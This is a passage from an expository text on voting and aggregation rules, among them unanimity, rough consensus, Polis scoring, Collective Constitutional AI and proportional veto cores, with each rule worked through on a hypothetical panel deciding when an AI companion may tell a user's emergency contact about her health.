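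The earlier panel illustrates how large the effect can be. Each of its 25 members has evidence that is right with probability 0.6, the proposal is as likely to be right as wrong, and both errors are equally bad. Let *s* be the probability that a member votes for the proposal when her own evidence points against it. Another member votes for a right proposal with probability *g* = 0.6 + 0.4*s* and for a wrong one with probability *b* = 0.4 + 0.6*s*. In equilibrium, the other 24 members' votes in favour must offset her contrary evidence, so (*g*/*b*)²⁴ = 0.6/0.4. This gives *s* ≈ 0.92, and the proposal passes with probability *g*²⁵ if right and *b*²⁵ if wrong.

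| Rule and behaviour | Wrong proposal passes | Right proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, members follow their own evidence | 15% | 85% |
| Unanimity, members follow their own evidence | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 350,000 |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 29% | 44% |

Strategic voting under unanimity therefore produces more errors of both kinds than simple majority does. With these numbers, the chance that a wrong proposal passes rises from 21% on a panel of three to 28% on a panel of 12, and approaches 30% as the panel grows further. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise find that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, by contrast, the probability of error falls towards zero as the panel grows.

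*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six. The equivalent of a conviction required either a majority or every vote, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups under unanimity wrongly convicted less often than groups under majority rule. One likely reason is that people sometimes vote erratically, and a single vote to acquit blocks a unanimous conviction.

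Real juries talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree ends in a mistrial, not an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both features to the model and finds that jurors with similar standards of doubt can do best by voting honestly, in which case unanimity does protect the innocent. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that a unanimity rule doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

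A panel of AI systems that vote separately on a factual question fits the original model better than a jury does, if the systems reason about when their votes matter. The argument has little force on the moral part of the companion question. A member who opposes disclosure on principle doesn't share a goal with the other 24, so their votes give her no reason to change hers.

### Absence of objection

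A *consent rule* passes a proposal unless someone raises an objection that the procedure accepts. The proposal's supporters don't need to win over people who have no view. If 20 panel members favoured the companion proposal and five were undecided, it would fail under unanimity but pass under a consent rule.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group has rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. Objectors give their reasons, the group considers them, and the chair judges whether the group has answered them. Members may hum for or against an idea to give the chair a rough sense of its support, but the hum is meant to start a discussion. On Resnick's account, a group with 100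 people in favour and five against may lack rough consensus if the five have an objection that nobody has answered, while a group with five in favour and 100 against may have it if the hundred have no such objection.

Suppose the six opponents with a long-term illness say that users confided under a promise of secrecy. The panel therefore applies the change only to what users say after it takes effect. Two other opponents point out that an emergency contact may be an abusive partner, so the panel requires each user to name a contact for this purpose. The ninth opponent says only that she dislikes the idea, and the chair rules that this does not count as an objection. The amended proposal passes and addresses two real problems that the 16 supporters could have ignored under simple majority.

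The 16–9 count could equally have ended in rejection, so the outcome under a consent rule is not a function of the votes, and May's conditions do not directly apply. Whoever decides which objections count holds much of the power. Engineers can often settle an objection by building the system and seeing whether it works, but there is no comparable test for the claim that an AI companion must never break a confidence. A chair could treat that claim as decisive or as a preference, so a developer that appoints the chair may in effect decide the matter.

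*Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017) studied whether people want rules of this kind. Under one rule, a group accepts an argument only if every member accepts it. Under another, the group can also accept it if some members accept it and the rest are undecided. Neither rule contradicts any member's judgment. In randomised experiments, participants generally preferred that the position with the most votes win, though not in every condition. The researchers varied whether the minority was one person in ten or four. They also varied whether members would have to defend the result, whether they would share the blame for a mistake, and whether the decision would harm someone. They expected these last three conditions to favour outcomes that contradict nobody, and all three could apply to a panel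 deciding whether to expose a user's secret.

How silent members are counted can matter as much as the decision rule. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) scored the same 100 recorded human discussions in several ways. Full consensus occurred in 24% of groups when the researchers carried forward each member's last tracked solution, 52% when they used the answers members submitted, and 57% when they ignored members who had posted no message. Simulated groups of language models showed too much agreement. A lack of objections from a panel of AI models is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than a lack of objections from a panel of people.

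### Polis: agreement inside every group

*Cross-group agreement* measures support separately inside each group of voters and then combines the results, so that one large group cannot carry a proposal alone. Its best-known form comes from Polis, an open-source website for large public discussions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. *Collect votes.* Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1, −1 and 0. Where someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes.
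2. *Draw a map.* A standard technique called principal components analysis finds the two directions in which participants differ most, and Polis places each person on the resulting plane. People who voted alike end up close together. Those who voted on few statements would bunch in the middle, so Polis moves them outwards by a factor of √(*C*/*Cₚ*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* the number that the person voted on.
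3. *Find groups.* An algorithm called *k*-means divides the map into clusters of nearby people. Polis tries two to five clusters and keeps the number that separates people best.
4. *Estimate agreement in each group.* If *A* members of a group agree with a statement and *N* members vote on it, the estimate is (*A* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Passes count in *N*, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* explains. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so that it starts at one half when nobody has voted and a few votes cannot push it to 0 or 1.
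5. *Multiply.* The statement's score is the product of the estimates for all the groups.

The score is ∏ (*A* + 1)/(*N* + 2) over the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the same derivation. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) also use the formula in *The Structure of Bridging*, and they checked their version against official Polis scores.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether and how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and after moderation and the removal of people who cast few votes, the analysis covered 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The participants divided into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and supported fair regulation. Wording affected agreement, as the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute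 that taxi service could improve.

Polis itself would not suit the companion vote, because Small and colleagues say it needs dozens of people and tens of statements and is inappropriate for specific yes-or-no questions. Its scoring formula still works if the organisers name the groups beforehand. The estimated agreement is (14 + 1)/(17 + 2) = 15/19 among the 17 members without a long-term illness and (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 3/10 among the eight with one. The product is about 0.24. A rival proposal that also won 16 votes, 11 from the first group and five from the second, would score 12/19 × 6/10, or about 0.38. It would rank higher under the formula, although the two proposals would be equal under simple majority.

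A vote in the smaller group counts for more. One extra supporter with a long-term illness would raise the original proposal's score by 0.079, while one extra supporter among the others would raise it by 0.016. With named groups, the rule is therefore not anonymous, since the result changes if two members of different groups swap ballots. When Polis finds the groups from the votes, it treats everyone alike, but the rule may not be monotonic, meaning that a statement's score can fall because someone switched to supporting it. This can happen when the changed vote tips the choice from two clusters to three, which multiplies the score by another factor below one.

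### Scoring by the least supportive group

A simpler method scores a proposal by its share of support in the group that supports it least. Remesh, a commercial platform for large online dialogues, uses this minimum. Blair and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of supporters, the minimum is highest when each group has the same *rate* of support, whereas the product is highest when each group contributes the same *number* of supporters, or as nearly the same as group sizes allow.

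| Source of the 16 votes | Polis score | Share in least supportive group |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 17 others, 2 of 8 with a long-term illness | 0.24 | 25% |
| 11 of 17 others, 5 of 8 with a long-term illness | 0.38 | 63% |
| 8 of 17 others, 8 of 8 with a long-term illness | 0.43 | 47% |

The product ranks the proposal in the last row highest, even though most of the larger group opposes it. The minimum ranks the proposal with a majority in both groups highest. The minimum seems the better fit here for a rule meant to show that every group can accept a proposal. But it leaves out support outside the least supportive group, and in a group of eight a single vote moves it by more than 12 percentage points. Adding groups can also lower it but never raise it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) takes no firm position on how to aggregate people's wishes.

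Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the minimum to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They ran the process once for each topic with the US public. Participants learned about the issue, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Each person saw only a small fraction of the answers, so software estimated the missing votes. The team ranked answers by their lowest support in any demographic group, GPT-4 turned the top ones into draft clauses, and experts and then the public helped revise the draft. A run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Final support was between 75% and 81% overall, and at least 70% to 75% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. This support cannot be attributed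 to the minimum alone, because the text went through several revisions and no other scoring rule was tried on the same answers.

In their vaccine dialogue, 273 participants were asked what an AI should do when there is no medical consensus. Several answers each had 55% support overall. One was to provide all available information and refer people to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This answer had 63% support among people aged 55 and over but 46% among those under 34. Two others, describing the debate with the arguments on each side and avoiding the subject altogether, each had at least 51% support in every displayed group. Taking the minimum across groups filters out the first answer, which divides the ages, but gives equal scores to the other two, which contradict each other. By the estimated votes, at least a tenth of participants agreed with both. Scoring statements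 separately can show that each is acceptable without showing which one people would choose.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full application of these ideas to a language model, in an experiment whose models date from 2023. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to choose the principles for a model's training. They built on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles in plain language and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them.

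They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The team supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. The moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the ground that the model cannot do so. A proposal like the companion's might therefore never have reached a vote.

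Polis found two opinion groups. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's own constitution, which would make the two comparable and training likely to work. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. The companion proposal would score 0.24 and its evenly supported rival 0.38, both far below the cut-off.

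The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
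| School mathematics (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who compared answers side by side. A 22-point gap means they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It scored two to three percentage points lower on matching the opinions of every US political group, probably because it more often gave no opinion.

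The experiment shows that a developer can use a public vote to build a working model with little loss of ability. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, so the experiment does not show that the model does what the public voted for. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and the companion question involves one between privacy and safety.

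In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public sets objectives and experts write the detailed rules. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The objection is too strong for the two opinion groups, because either could block a statement by opposing it, but it holds for a minority that does not form its own group. If 10% of participants opposed a statement and were spread evenly over both groups, while everyone else agreed, the score would be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement would enter the constitution.

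### Who draws the groups

The same ballots can produce very different scores depending on how the panel's members are grouped, so whoever draws the groups can do much to determine the result. Suppose that 13 members are under 50 and 12 are older, and that eight in each age group support the companion proposal. Grouping members by age gives the proposal a score of 9/15 × 9/14, or about 0.39, while grouping them by illness gives 0.24. Grouping them by their votes on the proposal itself would put all nine opponents in one group and give a score below 0.09.

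The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges that the score can vary significantly depending on the groups. Blair and colleagues found an example in approval ballots from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. He ranked first of 12 candidates on both measures that Blair and colleagues propose, but 11th on the Polis score because of how the algorithm had divided the voters.

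Missing votes make the problem worse. Blair and colleagues hid most of the French votes by imitating how Polis selects statements to show, and at low rates of observation the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from complete data. In the Polis datasets they examined, participants had cast a median of 15.5% of possible votes. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, each participant cast votes equal to roughly a seventh of the final number of statements. This is less worrying than the similar rate suggests, because it came to about 38 votes per person from which to find the groups, while a 15% rate leaves each French voter, with 12 or 16 candidates, about two votes.

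To avoid choosing one set of groups, Blair and colleagues use each of the other statements on the ballot to split participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. They score a proposal on every split and average the results. One version amounts to adding up how often each pair of the proposal's supporters disagrees on the other statements. They prove that a measure must be an average over these splits if it treats voters alike, if it does not change when every voter is duplicated, and if its score on two combined sets of statements is the weighted average of its scores on each. On the French ballots, their rankings stayed stable when most votes were missing.

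Finding groups from voting patterns requires votes on several statements, and the companion vote has only one proposal. The organisers could ask the panel to vote on 20 related statements about privacy and health. Otherwise they have to name the groups before the vote and defend their choice. Grouping by illness is easier to defend than grouping by age, because members with a long-term illness are the most likely to live with the consequences. Publishing the score under several reasonable groupings would at least show whether the result depends on the choice of groups.

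Under both the product and the minimum, a few people who form their own group can keep a proposal's score low even if everyone else supports it. Rules based on a proportional veto instead tie a minority's blocking power to its size.

### Does broad agreement reward bland statements?

Ranking statements by cross-group agreement can push general ones to the top, because statements become easier to agree with as they leave out the hard choice. "The companion should care about users' safety and respect their privacy" would probably score close to 1 in any set of groups, but it would not help the developer decide what the companion should do when the user stops taking her medicine. The public constitution includes principles favouring the "most friendly" answer and the "most respectful" one. The low polarisation in that vote may partly reflect how general such statements were, though Huang and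 colleagues read it as a sign that people largely agree about how chatbots should behave.

The Uber discussion offers a partial reply, since both sides supported compulsory liability insurance, a concrete rule with a cost. Seattle's Polis discussion of a $15 minimum wage is less encouraging, because the top statements under two different measures would not help a legislator set the wage. The top statement under the Polis score, with 59% approval, was a prediction that customers would pay more and a worry that they might spend less. Under one of the measures of Blair and colleagues, the top statement was that something had to be done about inequality and that the policy was "a good if imperfect start".

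Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes among the statements used to split the participants. People or a language model would judge which statements have substance. This measures disagreement better, but a platitude could still win. A simpler approach would be for organisers to accept only statements that specify what the AI system does in a described case. Every option for the companion would then have to specify whether the companion tells the emergency contact, and under what conditions.

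Drafters can also search for wording that more groups accept. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, describes a system that uses language models to simulate how different groups would respond to a policy and to find rewrites that raise agreement while preserving its intent. The chosen rewrite raised simulated agreement, but the simulation initially matched real opinion poorly, so the thesis treats the result as a way to screen drafts, not as a forecast. A separate survey found 58.1% agreement with a proposition but had no comparison group that saw the original wording. The requirement to preserve intent matters most, because without it a system could raise agreement just by deleting whatever people object to. In the companion example, the policy could be rewritten so that the companion asks each user at the start whether she wants anyone told, which would still give a definite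 answer in the medicine case and might win votes from both groups.

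## Letting a minority block in proportion to its size

Under a two-thirds rule, it takes nine of the panel's 25 members to block a change. Under a unanimity rule, it takes only one. A *proportional veto* makes blocking power grow gradually with a group's size, so a group with a quarter of the votes can rule out roughly a quarter of the options, provided its members agree on which ones are worst.

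This needs more than two options, so suppose the panel considers five things the companion could do when the user stops taking her medicine:

- *Telling*: it tells her emergency contact at once.
- *Warning*: it says that it will tell the contact in a week unless she speaks to a doctor first.
- *Asking*: it asks her permission to tell the contact and accepts a refusal.
- *Urging*: it presses her to call her doctor and tells nobody.
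- *Silence*: it does nothing, which is the default.

The panel members rank all five and mark the ones they find acceptable.

| Panel members | Ranking, best to worst | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 16 supporters of telling | Telling, warning, asking, urging, silence | Telling, warning |
| 6 opponents with a long-term illness | Asking, urging, silence, warning, telling | Asking, urging, silence |
| 3 other opponents | Urging, asking, warning, telling, silence | Urging, asking |

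### Moulin's proportional veto core

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed *voting by veto*. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns, each striking out the remaining option they like least. Nobody ends up with their worst option, but the result can depend on who goes first, and there must be exactly one more option than voters. Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, removed both problems by giving vetoes to groups of voters instead of individuals.

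*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) defines the *proportional veto core* as the set of options that no group of voters blocks. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can veto the largest whole number of options below *mk*/*n*. The group *blocks* an option if there is a set of options that every member prefers to it, and the group can veto everything outside that set. The group could then force an outcome that all its members like better.

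With 25 voters and five options, a group of five can't strike any option, six can strike one, 11 can strike two and 16 can strike three. The 16 supporters all prefer telling and warning to the rest, so they can strike asking, urging and silence. The six opponents with a long-term illness can strike telling. That leaves warning, which is the supporters' second choice and the six opponents' second-worst. The six have therefore avoided only their worst option.

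Whether that result is better depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 who rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority wants *a*, but the veto core contains only *b*. If the options are meeting times, *b* probably suits most people, while *a* leaves the hall half empty. If they are candidates for president, *b* would face constant opposition from 60% of the public. The companion seems more like the meeting, because a user who finds its behaviour intolerable can stop confiding in it.

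Ianovski and Kondratev's *veto by consumption* shows why some option always survives. The *m* options are represented by cakes of equal size. All *n* voters eat at the same speed, each from the remaining cake she likes least, and the last cake to disappear wins. If a group of *k* voters could block the winner, the cakes its members like no better than the winner would all be among the options the group could strike. Members eat only those cakes, because the winner lasts until the end. Together they eat *mk*/*n* cakes, but they can strike fewer than *mk*/*n* options, so they would run out of cakes before the end, which means no group can block the winner.

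Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option, and that any other anonymous way of distributing vetoes with the same guarantee leaves at least as many options. The core satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity, but it often fails to choose a single winner. With many voters, few options and random rankings, it contains half the options on average. With two options, it reduces to simple majority, because blocking one of them takes 13 of 25 voters. The nine opponents on the panel's original yes-or-no ballot would therefore gain nothing from it.

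*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the proportional veto core to choosing several winners, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends it to producing a ranking.

### Three reasons to withhold consent

A ranking doesn't show which options a voter could live with. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore use both each voter's preferences and the set of options she approves. Their rules return every option to which the group as a whole consents. That may be all of them or none, and someone else chooses among them afterwards. They give three reasons for withholding consent:

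- *Insufficient support*: too few voters approve the option.
- *Minority protection*: the option comes at a disproportionate cost to some minority.
- *A decisively better option*: something clearly superior is available.

Threshold rules deal with insufficient support, and Dong and colleagues prove that they are the only rules that meet four conditions. The main condition is independence, which means that the verdict on an option depends only on which voters approve it, whatever they think of the other options. Given independence, anonymity and monotonicity allow only a threshold rule for each option, much as in Dietrich and List's result for a single proposal. Dong and colleagues also require that two options get the same verdict if every voter rates them identically, which makes the threshold the same for every option.

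Independence disadvantages minorities. Telling has 16 approvals whether its nine opponents consider it the worst thing the companion could do or merely prefer something else. A rule that reflects this difference must take into account how voters compare telling with the other options, so it cannot satisfy independence.

### The disapproval veto core

For minority protection, Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's core. Under the *disapproval veto core*, a group blocks an option if none of its members approves it and

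share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − (group size)/(number of voters).

The six opponents with a long-term illness all rank telling last, so they prefer four of the five options to it, a share of 0.8. A group of six can block an option if that share is more than 1 − 6/25 = 0.76, so they block telling. Five of them could not, because they would need a share of more than 1 − 5/25 = 0.8.

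The six must also agree on which options are better than telling. If one of them disliked silence even more than telling, the only options that all six preferred to telling would be asking, urging and warning. Those are 0.6 of the options, which is enough only for a group of 11 or more to block telling. The other five would be too few to block it on their own, so the panel would consent to telling.

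Dong and colleagues argue that any rule that protects minorities and can be held to account must reject at least every option the disapproval veto core rejects. They require such a rule to link every rejected option to the groups responsible, and whether a group counts as responsible must depend only on its own members' views. A minority that approves nothing and ranks the options in exactly the opposite order to the majority must be able to block its worst options, up to its share of the vote. A group must also keep its power to block an option if a member comes to prefer more options to that one, or approves more of the other options.

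### Why voters must both rank and approve

Approvals can change the result even when the rankings stay the same. Suppose the 16 supporters of telling would also accept asking, which they rank third. Moulin's core still excludes asking, because the 16 prefer telling and warning to it. The disapproval veto core includes it, because only voters who disapprove of an option can help block it, and everyone now approves of asking. The panel would consent to both warning and asking.

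Using rankings alone can also select an option that nobody approves of. Suppose 25 members rank 26 options, and each member approves of all but her last two choices. Each member has a different last choice, but they all rank the same option second to last. Each member can block her last choice, which eliminates the 25 options that have 24 approvals each and leaves only the option with no approvals in Moulin's core. Dong and colleagues give a similar example. The disapproval veto core doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it never blocks more than Moulin's core does.

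Approvals alone don't show which option a group likes least. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show that making up the missing rankings doesn't solve this problem. For example, three voters choosing among *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* approve {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*}. If a tie-break happens to put *a* third in every ranking, each voter vetoes the option ranked last. That eliminates *b*, *c* and *d*, so *a* wins even though nobody approves it.

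Their own rule for approval ballots gives more protection to voters who approve many options. If every member of a group approves at least a share *s* of the options, and the group makes up more than 1 − *s* of the voters, at least one member approves the winner. On the panel, this protects any 11 members who each approve at least three of the five options. Choosing the option with the most approvals guarantees the same only for groups of 16 or more. Neither guarantee helps the six opponents with a long-term illness, although they agree completely, because protecting such a small group requires rankings.

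### The approval-weighted veto core

The disapproval veto core protects minorities but does not require much support. Dong and colleagues fix this by treating vetoes as purchases. Each of *n* voters gets a budget of 1/*n*, and excluding one of *m* options costs 1/*m*. On the panel, each member has 0.04 and an exclusion costs 0.20. Members must spend slightly less than their whole budget, so five members fall just short and an exclusion takes six.

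Doubling every budget guarantees that no option passes with less than half the voters' approval, because a majority of disapprovers can then afford to exclude anything. But it also doubles the power of every small group, and three of the 25 members could strike their shared worst option. The *approval-weighted veto core* instead sets each voter's budget separately for each option, at one divided by the number of voters who approve it. A group whose members all disapprove of an option blocks it if

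(group size)/(number of approvals) > 1 − (share of options that every member prefers to it).

Telling has 16 approvals. For members who rank it last, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Four such members are enough, since 4/16 = 0.25, but three are not, since 3/16 ≈ 0.19. Four of the six opponents with a long-term illness could therefore block telling.

Even together, the six still could not block warning. They prefer three options to it, so they would need a share above 0.4, and with 16 approvals their share is 6/16 = 0.375. All nine opponents have a share of 9/16 ≈ 0.56, but they would need more than 0.6 because they agree on only two better options, asking and urging.

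Dong and colleagues compare rules by their *veto power*, the share of options that a group of a given size can exclude whatever the others do. Under the disapproval veto core, a group of *s* voters out of *n* has a veto power of *s*/*n*. Under the approval-weighted version, a group of up to half the voters has a veto power of *s*/(*n* − *s*), because in the worst case everyone outside the group approves the option. With 21 approvals, for instance, four members could no longer exclude their worst option, since 4/21 is only 0.19.

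| Size of group, of 25 | Majority threshold | Two-thirds threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 32% | 48% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 36% | 56% | 72% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | 48% | 92% | 96% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Under the approval-weighted rule, small groups have little more power than their share of the vote. A majority can exclude any option, because one that fewer than half the voters approve never receives consent.

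How much support an option needs beyond one half depends on its opponents. It needs 21 approvals from the panel if they all rank it last out of five, but 13 may be enough if they disagree about what would be better. On a ballot with two options, where each voter approves only the one she prefers, an option needs approval from two thirds of voters, which is the neutral two-thirds rule that List describes. The rule would accept neither option in the original 16–9 vote. The nine opponents could block telling, since 9/16 is more than 1/2, and silence has too few approvals. The organisers would then need a fallback, because the panel would have rejected the default as well.

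Weighting by approvals also prevents new opponents from making an option harder to block. Suppose five people join the panel who disapprove of telling but rank only urging above it. Under the disapproval veto core, the six members who rank telling last are now six of 30 and can no longer block it. Under the approval-weighted rule, telling still has 16 approvals and four members can still block it. The same kind of reversal is possible with doubled budgets, and Dong and colleagues found that it could occur in 56 of their 60 kidney-allocation cases.

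A further step excludes options when something decisively better exists, by comparing the remaining options in pairs. A voter counts for one option over another if she approves only that one, or if she disapproves of both and prefers it. If any option has every voter's approval, only options that everyone approves survive. When the 16 supporters also accept asking, this step removes warning, although 16 of the 25 members prefer warning to asking. Their preference doesn't count because they approve both. People who think a vote should settle which acceptable option is best may find this hard to accept.

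### How often the rules fail on real and simulated votes

Dong and colleagues applied the rules to five datasets:

- *CoVal*: 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag answers as unacceptable.
- *Synthetic*: 600 computer-generated elections with 50 voters and five options.
- *Political*: nine sets of ballots from surveys and experiments around real elections.
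- *Kidney*: 60 cases based on 301 people's views of what should matter in allocating kidneys, applied to 100 imaginary recipients.
- *Moral Machine*: 60 cases with 137 countries as the voters and 100 random policies for self-driving cars as the options. The countries' preferences come from an online experiment about accidents.

They counted how often a majority threshold accepted an option that some group of disapprovers could have blocked with less than their standard budgets of 1/*n* each. They also counted how often the disapproval veto core accepted an option that fewer than half the voters approved.

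| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold fails to protect a minority | Disapproval veto core accepts an option with under half the approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted veto core had no failures of either kind, as the theorems guarantee. The experiment also shows how common the other rules' failures are. In the political data, the least popular option that the disapproval veto core accepted typically had only 4% approval, so that rule is a poor choice as the only test of consent. The approval-weighted rule accepted about as many options as the majority threshold did, so in these data it protected minorities without rejecting many more options overall.

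The approval-weighted rule did less well at excluding inferior options. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one answer had everyone's approval, and in 132 of those the rule also accepted an answer that someone had flagged. The pairwise step removes all such answers.

CoVal is the closest of the five to a vote on AI behaviour, and a majority threshold failed a minority there in about one case in six. That figure treats every unflagged answer as an approval, although flagging was optional. Dong and colleagues also left out the questions where nobody flagged anything, so the rate across all questions would be lower. For the kidney cases, they calculated approvals from people's stated priorities and didn't ask which recipients were acceptable.

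The zero for the majority threshold in the political data may be due more to incomplete ballots than to voters' actual preferences. Many people ranked only their favourites, and Dong and colleagues treated the remaining options as tied. Since a group needs a shared view of what is worst to block an option, they recommend asking voters about the options they like least.

### Who writes the list of options

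A veto over a share of the options depends on how many options there are. For a group that agrees on its worst option, the numbers on the panel are:

| Options on the list | Members needed, disapproval veto core | Members needed, approval-weighted core with 16 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 26 | 1 | 1 |

If five versions of asking were added to the list, three members could block telling under the disapproval veto core, even though nobody's opinion of telling had changed. With 26 options, each member could veto an option on her own, much as under unanimity.

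Supporters of telling could exploit this by splitting it into "tell by phone" and "tell by text message". Suppose the six opponents with a long-term illness put both at the bottom of a six-option list, with the phone call last. They can still block the phone call. But they prefer only four of the six options to the text message, a share of 0.67, and a group of six needs more than 0.76, so the text message gets through. Under the approval-weighted rule, they can block both versions, because 6/16 is more than the 2/6 required. If the supporters add "tell by email", the requirement rises to 3/7 and one version of telling gets through. Adding near-copies of an option therefore makes it harder to block them all under a proportional veto, whereas near-copies split the vote when only first choices count, as in the earlier example.

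*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) defends counting each copy of an option separately when an AI system writes the options. Suppose a language model produces 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. A rule that ignores copies treats the 99 as a single option and selects the insulting summary. Under the proportional veto core, a small minority can block that summary because it prefers nearly everything else the model writes. On this view, how often the model produces an option measures how much of the range of opinion that option represents.

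That makes the source of the options politically important, and Chooi and colleagues agree that it must be broadly acceptable to voters. They suggest using a model without political fine-tuning, or one that writes from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. For large populations, their procedure samples a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter to remove the statement she likes least, until one remains. The number of statements needed depends on the desired precision, not the population size. By their formula, keeping the error in a group's blocking power within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 10,800 statements and nearly as many answers from voters.

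For a few companion behaviours, the organisers could instead let both supporters and opponents of telling propose additions to the list, merge options that differ only in detail, and finalise the list before anyone ranks it. They could also rerun the count on several reasonable lists and publish any differences in the results.

### Strategic voting and a two-thirds version

Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully and leave strategic voting for future work. In the companion example, if the 16 supporters of telling admit that they could accept asking, the full rule, including the pairwise step, selects asking. If ten of them withhold that approval, they can block asking, because their share is 10/15 ≈ 0.67 and they need only 0.6 when they prefer two of the five options to it. The result is then warning, which they prefer. The rule works only if voters say what they can tolerate,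 but here they get a worse result by doing so. Moulin's core can also reward dishonest rankings, and Ianovski and Kondratev give an efficient method for finding out whether a voter could gain from one, if that voter judges a set of possible winners by its worst member.

Another open question is whether a natural rule can give small groups roughly proportional power and still have a two-thirds threshold. Tripling everyone's budget under the disapproval veto core produces that threshold, but it would also let two of the 25 members strike an option from a list of five. A panel that wants both properties could require two-thirds approval as well as the approval-weighted test. Telling, warning and silence would then all fail on the 25-member panel, and asking would pass only if enough supporters of telling admitted that they could accept it.

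## Giving some voters more weight than others

A panel can also protect the eight members with a long-term illness by counting each of their votes more than once. A voter's *weight* is the number of votes hers counts as. Under *weighted majority*, a proposal passes if its supporters hold more than half of the total weight. Companies use this rule when they give shareholders one vote per share.

Suppose each of the eight has weight *w* and the other 17 members keep weight 1. The companion proposal then gets 14 + 2*w* votes in favor and 3 + 6*w* against.

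| Weight of members with a long-term illness | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | Passes |
| 2 | 18 | 15 | Passes |
| 2.75 | 19.5 | 19.5 | Tie, so the default stays |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | Fails |

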